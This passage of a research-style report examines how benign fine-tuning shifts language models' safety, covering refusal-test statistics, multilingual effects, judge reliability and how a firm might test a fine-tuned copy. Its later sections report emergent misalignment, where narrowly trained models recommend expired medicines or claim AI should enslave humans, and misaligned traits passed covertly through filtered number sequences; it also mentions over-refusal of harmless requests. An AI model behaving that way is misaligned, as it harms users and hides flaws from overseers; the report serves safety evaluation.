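or 1.65 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 6.8% to 13.2%. Suppose also that the shared model carried out 20 of the same requests, or 6.1%. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the difference of 3.9 points has a standard error of 2.1 and could be chance. But both models answered the same requests, so we can compare them one request at a time. If the copy newly complied with 16 requests and newly refused 3, the standard error of the difference drops to 1.3 points, and chance alone would give so uneven a split about four times in a thousand.

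All of this concerns the choice of requests. A second copy trained on the same data with a different seed would have a different true rate, and testing the first copy on more requests can't show how large that difference is. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 3 points between the true rates of such copies, based roughly on the median gap of 5 points between seeds in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

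| Design | Error from requests (points) | Error from seeds (points) | Combined (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, 330 requests | 1.65 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| One copy, 1,320 requests | 0.83 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Five copies, the same 330 requests | at most 1.65 | 1.3 | at most 2.1 |

Testing four times as many requests barely reduces the error, while adding four more copies of the model cuts it by more than a third. The largest results in the field are too big for either source of chance variation to explain. Guo and colleagues, for example, measured a rise from 6.2% to 75.4%, about twenty times the combined error of a single run. Comparisons between protective methods are more doubtful, because the copies often differ by two or three points and each method has been run only once.

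### Tests that disagree

Even a noise-free score depends on which requests the test contains and what the judge counts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took harmful requests from four collections and scored each separately. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B they trained on math problems gave far fewer harmful answers than the shared model on SORRY-Bench, but more on another collection.

Fraser and colleagues also compared two judges on copies trained with Alpaca. One judged whether the copy had complied, and the other whether its answer was harmful. Compliance was generally higher, since a copy can respond to a harmful request with something harmless. In the smallest Llama model, harmful answers often became rarer between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose. In one example, the copies were asked for insults to use on a relative. The Llama copy produced a mild remark about the economy and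 the Mistral copy produced a list of abuse, but the first judge counted both as compliance.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of disagreement across 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal fine-tunes and controlled adaptations of open models, tested alongside the models they came from. The changes in measured safety were large and often contradictory, and models frequently improved on some tests while getting worse on others. A good safety result for the original model is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a fine-tuned copy. The deployed models alone can't show that benign data caused the changes, because their makers may have added safety training, so the controlled adaptations are better evidence of the cause.

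Fine-tuning had similarly uneven effects on medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the models they came from, three other families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe, and the effect on MedGemma depended on model size. *SafeTune* (2026) reports a more uniform result, with 15 of 16 benign copies scoring below their shared models after one epoch of LoRA. But its score averages refusals over seven tests, so a copy that gained on two tests and lost on five would count as a loss. The average can show that refusal usually falls, but not whether a hospital's or law firm's own copy has become less safe in the situations it will meet.

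### Other languages

Most of the refusal tests behind the four views are in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, generated 1,000 harmless English examples in the style of Dolly and translated them into eight other languages, including Spanish and Irish. They trained six small chat models with LoRA, separately in each language and with three seeds. They then tested each copy on the SORRY-Bench requests, both in English and in the language of its training data. Including longer runs and checks on the settings, they tested 357 models.

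The table gives harmful compliance before and after one epoch, for the smallest model of each family.

| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | (the same) |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | (the same) |
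| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | (the same) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The Llama copy trained in Hindi became less safe in English and apparently safer in Hindi. The Qwen copies seem to have become safer in both languages, but Qwen3-0.6B also complied less with harmless requests after training, so the apparent gain in safety probably reflects general damage. The fourfold rise in compliance occurred in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, on Portuguese requests after training in Portuguese. The same model hardly changed on English requests after training in English. Scores on a short version of MMLU were not a reliable warning sign, because when compliance rose, they rose in some models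 and fell in others.

These runs used a strong LoRA setting, equivalent to a learning rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. With a correction scaled to a quarter of that strength, the Gemma-3-1B copies' compliance with English requests still rose from 30.2% to between 36.8% and 44.8%. The Llama copy's improvement in Hindi disappeared; its compliance was 25.3%, compared with 23.0% before training. So the direction of an effect in one language can depend on the settings as well. Compliance outside English usually started low, perhaps because the small models answered poorly in those languages. Some of the later rise may come from the models learning the language better.

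At each layer, Hawkins and colleagues also took the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved it. Training in English moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet the English-trained copies often stayed closest to the shared model's compliance rate. This counts against the first view if "close" means close in internal states. However, they measured the distance after reducing the states to two dimensions, which may have discarded much of the change.

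An English-speaking judge scored the non-English answers after machine translation, so people might not see the same harm. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) checked this in Korean in *Lost in Refusal*. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A safety classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, averaged over three seeds. They detected no change in the flagged rate in English. The Korean rate rose as much when they left Korean out of the training data, so a firm can't rule out a loss of safety in a language because it didn't train on that language.

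Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points in the copy from one seed, so the damage was real but smaller than the 14.1 points the classifier had found. One of the researchers had earlier read smaller samples and detected no rise. The classifier also flagged 5.5 points more of the copies' Korean answers to harmless requests, so it seems to react partly to the way a fine-tuned model writes. Judges in other studies may do the same.

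### Conduct that no refusal test covers

Benign training can change behaviour unrelated to refusal. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that training on everyday programming examples improved a model's Python but increased its stereotype bias. Training on medical exam questions improved medical accuracy but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Neither change necessarily affects how the copy answers a request about burglary.

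*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* covers the case closest to the heating firm's, with training data of 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. Strong refusals on SORRY-Bench fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits, and the loss was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal details. Copies trained on such data also became more likely to leak personal information. The firm's 300 replies presumably mention names and addresses, so a copy trained on them could refuse every harmful request and still give one customer's address to another.

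Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, is a more dramatic example, although the training data are not benign. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. These answers included advice that a bored user try expired medicines and claims that AI should enslave humans. For GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

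Copies trained in a similar way on secure code did not behave like this. Neither did copies trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters as well as their content. Copies they trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code copies usually still refused explicit harmful requests. The insecure-code copies would therefore have passed a refusal test, even though they recommended violence to people who had asked for ordinary advice.

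Later studies found the effect with other data, but their results differ on how common it is. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on 168 unrelated prompts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In that study, stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping more than 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues were doubtful about early stopping because their Qwen copies kept improving at the coding task after misalignment began to appear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to small features of the training data and may partly reflect how researchers test for it.

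The usual test asks from a handful to fifty questions and reduces the answers to one rate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so the rate depends a good deal on which questions are asked. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) replaced the single rate with eight, covering deception, discrimination, flattery, invented facts, abuse, hostility to humans, dangerous content and help with weapons of mass destruction. They used 3,202 test items, left out any from the same field as the training data, and compared each copy with its shared model on identical prompts. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, copies with nearly the same overall rate had quite different rates in the eight categories.

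The experiment is also reassuring for users with harmless data. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained matched copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these copies showed almost no misalignment. The result isn't conclusive, because they used only one seed and one fairly gentle recipe (a single epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵), but there is little reason to think that training on honest replies about boilers would make a copy hostile to humans.

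However, a firm can't always tell whether its data are harmless by reading them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure-code data, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. The heating firm's staff wrote its replies, but if a firm has another model write its training examples, the choice of that model matters.

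### What a retention test would need

A retention test has to compare the copy with the shared model on the same prompts, using the same template, system prompt, randomness setting and judge. The heating firm should test with the template, system prompt and randomness setting it will use with customers. It can't use published scores for the shared model as the baseline, because someone else measured them under other conditions.

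The prompts should include harmful requests, as well as harmless requests that sound dangerous, which reveal over-refusal. When Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed 47 refusals into their training data, five times each, this reduced the Korean rise more than a method that adjusts the gradients, but their fine-tuned model also refused more harmless requests. The firm should also ask ordinary questions where a bad answer could hurt someone, such as what to do about a smell of gas, and check whether the copy invents facts, agrees with customers who are wrong or reveals personal details. It should run all these tests in every language its customers write in, including those absent from the 300 replies.

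Each behaviour needs its own score, and the scores need different denominators. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as a good answer to a request for a weapon, but they exclude refusals when testing whether the fine-tuned model invents facts, because a refusal then leaves nothing to mark. They also set incoherent answers aside, much as Cao and colleagues did.

Testing more scores produces more false alarms. Eight behaviours in two languages give 16 comparisons, and if nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one would still cross the usual 5% threshold 56% of the time. Dividing the threshold by 16 corrects for this and makes each test only modestly less sensitive. If all k changed answers go in the same direction, the probability of that happening by chance is 2 × 0.5ᵏ, so six changed answers are enough for a single comparison and ten for the stricter threshold. Ten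 answers out of 330 is 3 percentage points, so the stricter test can still catch most of the losses that worry people.

The firm should also have someone read the answers on which the judge's verdict changed. In the Korean experiment, one reader marked 225 pairs of answers, and nearly all of the rise that reader found was in the 53 pairs where the classifier's verdict differed between the two models. Reading those 53 pairs and a sample of the rest would have been enough to show that the classifier overstated the rise.

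The number of seeds to train depends on the question. A researcher who claims that one method protects refusals better than another needs several copies for each method, because the claim covers any copy the method might produce. The firm will deploy one copy and can test it directly. The result applies only to that copy, so if the firm trains again, even on the same replies, it has to repeat the test.
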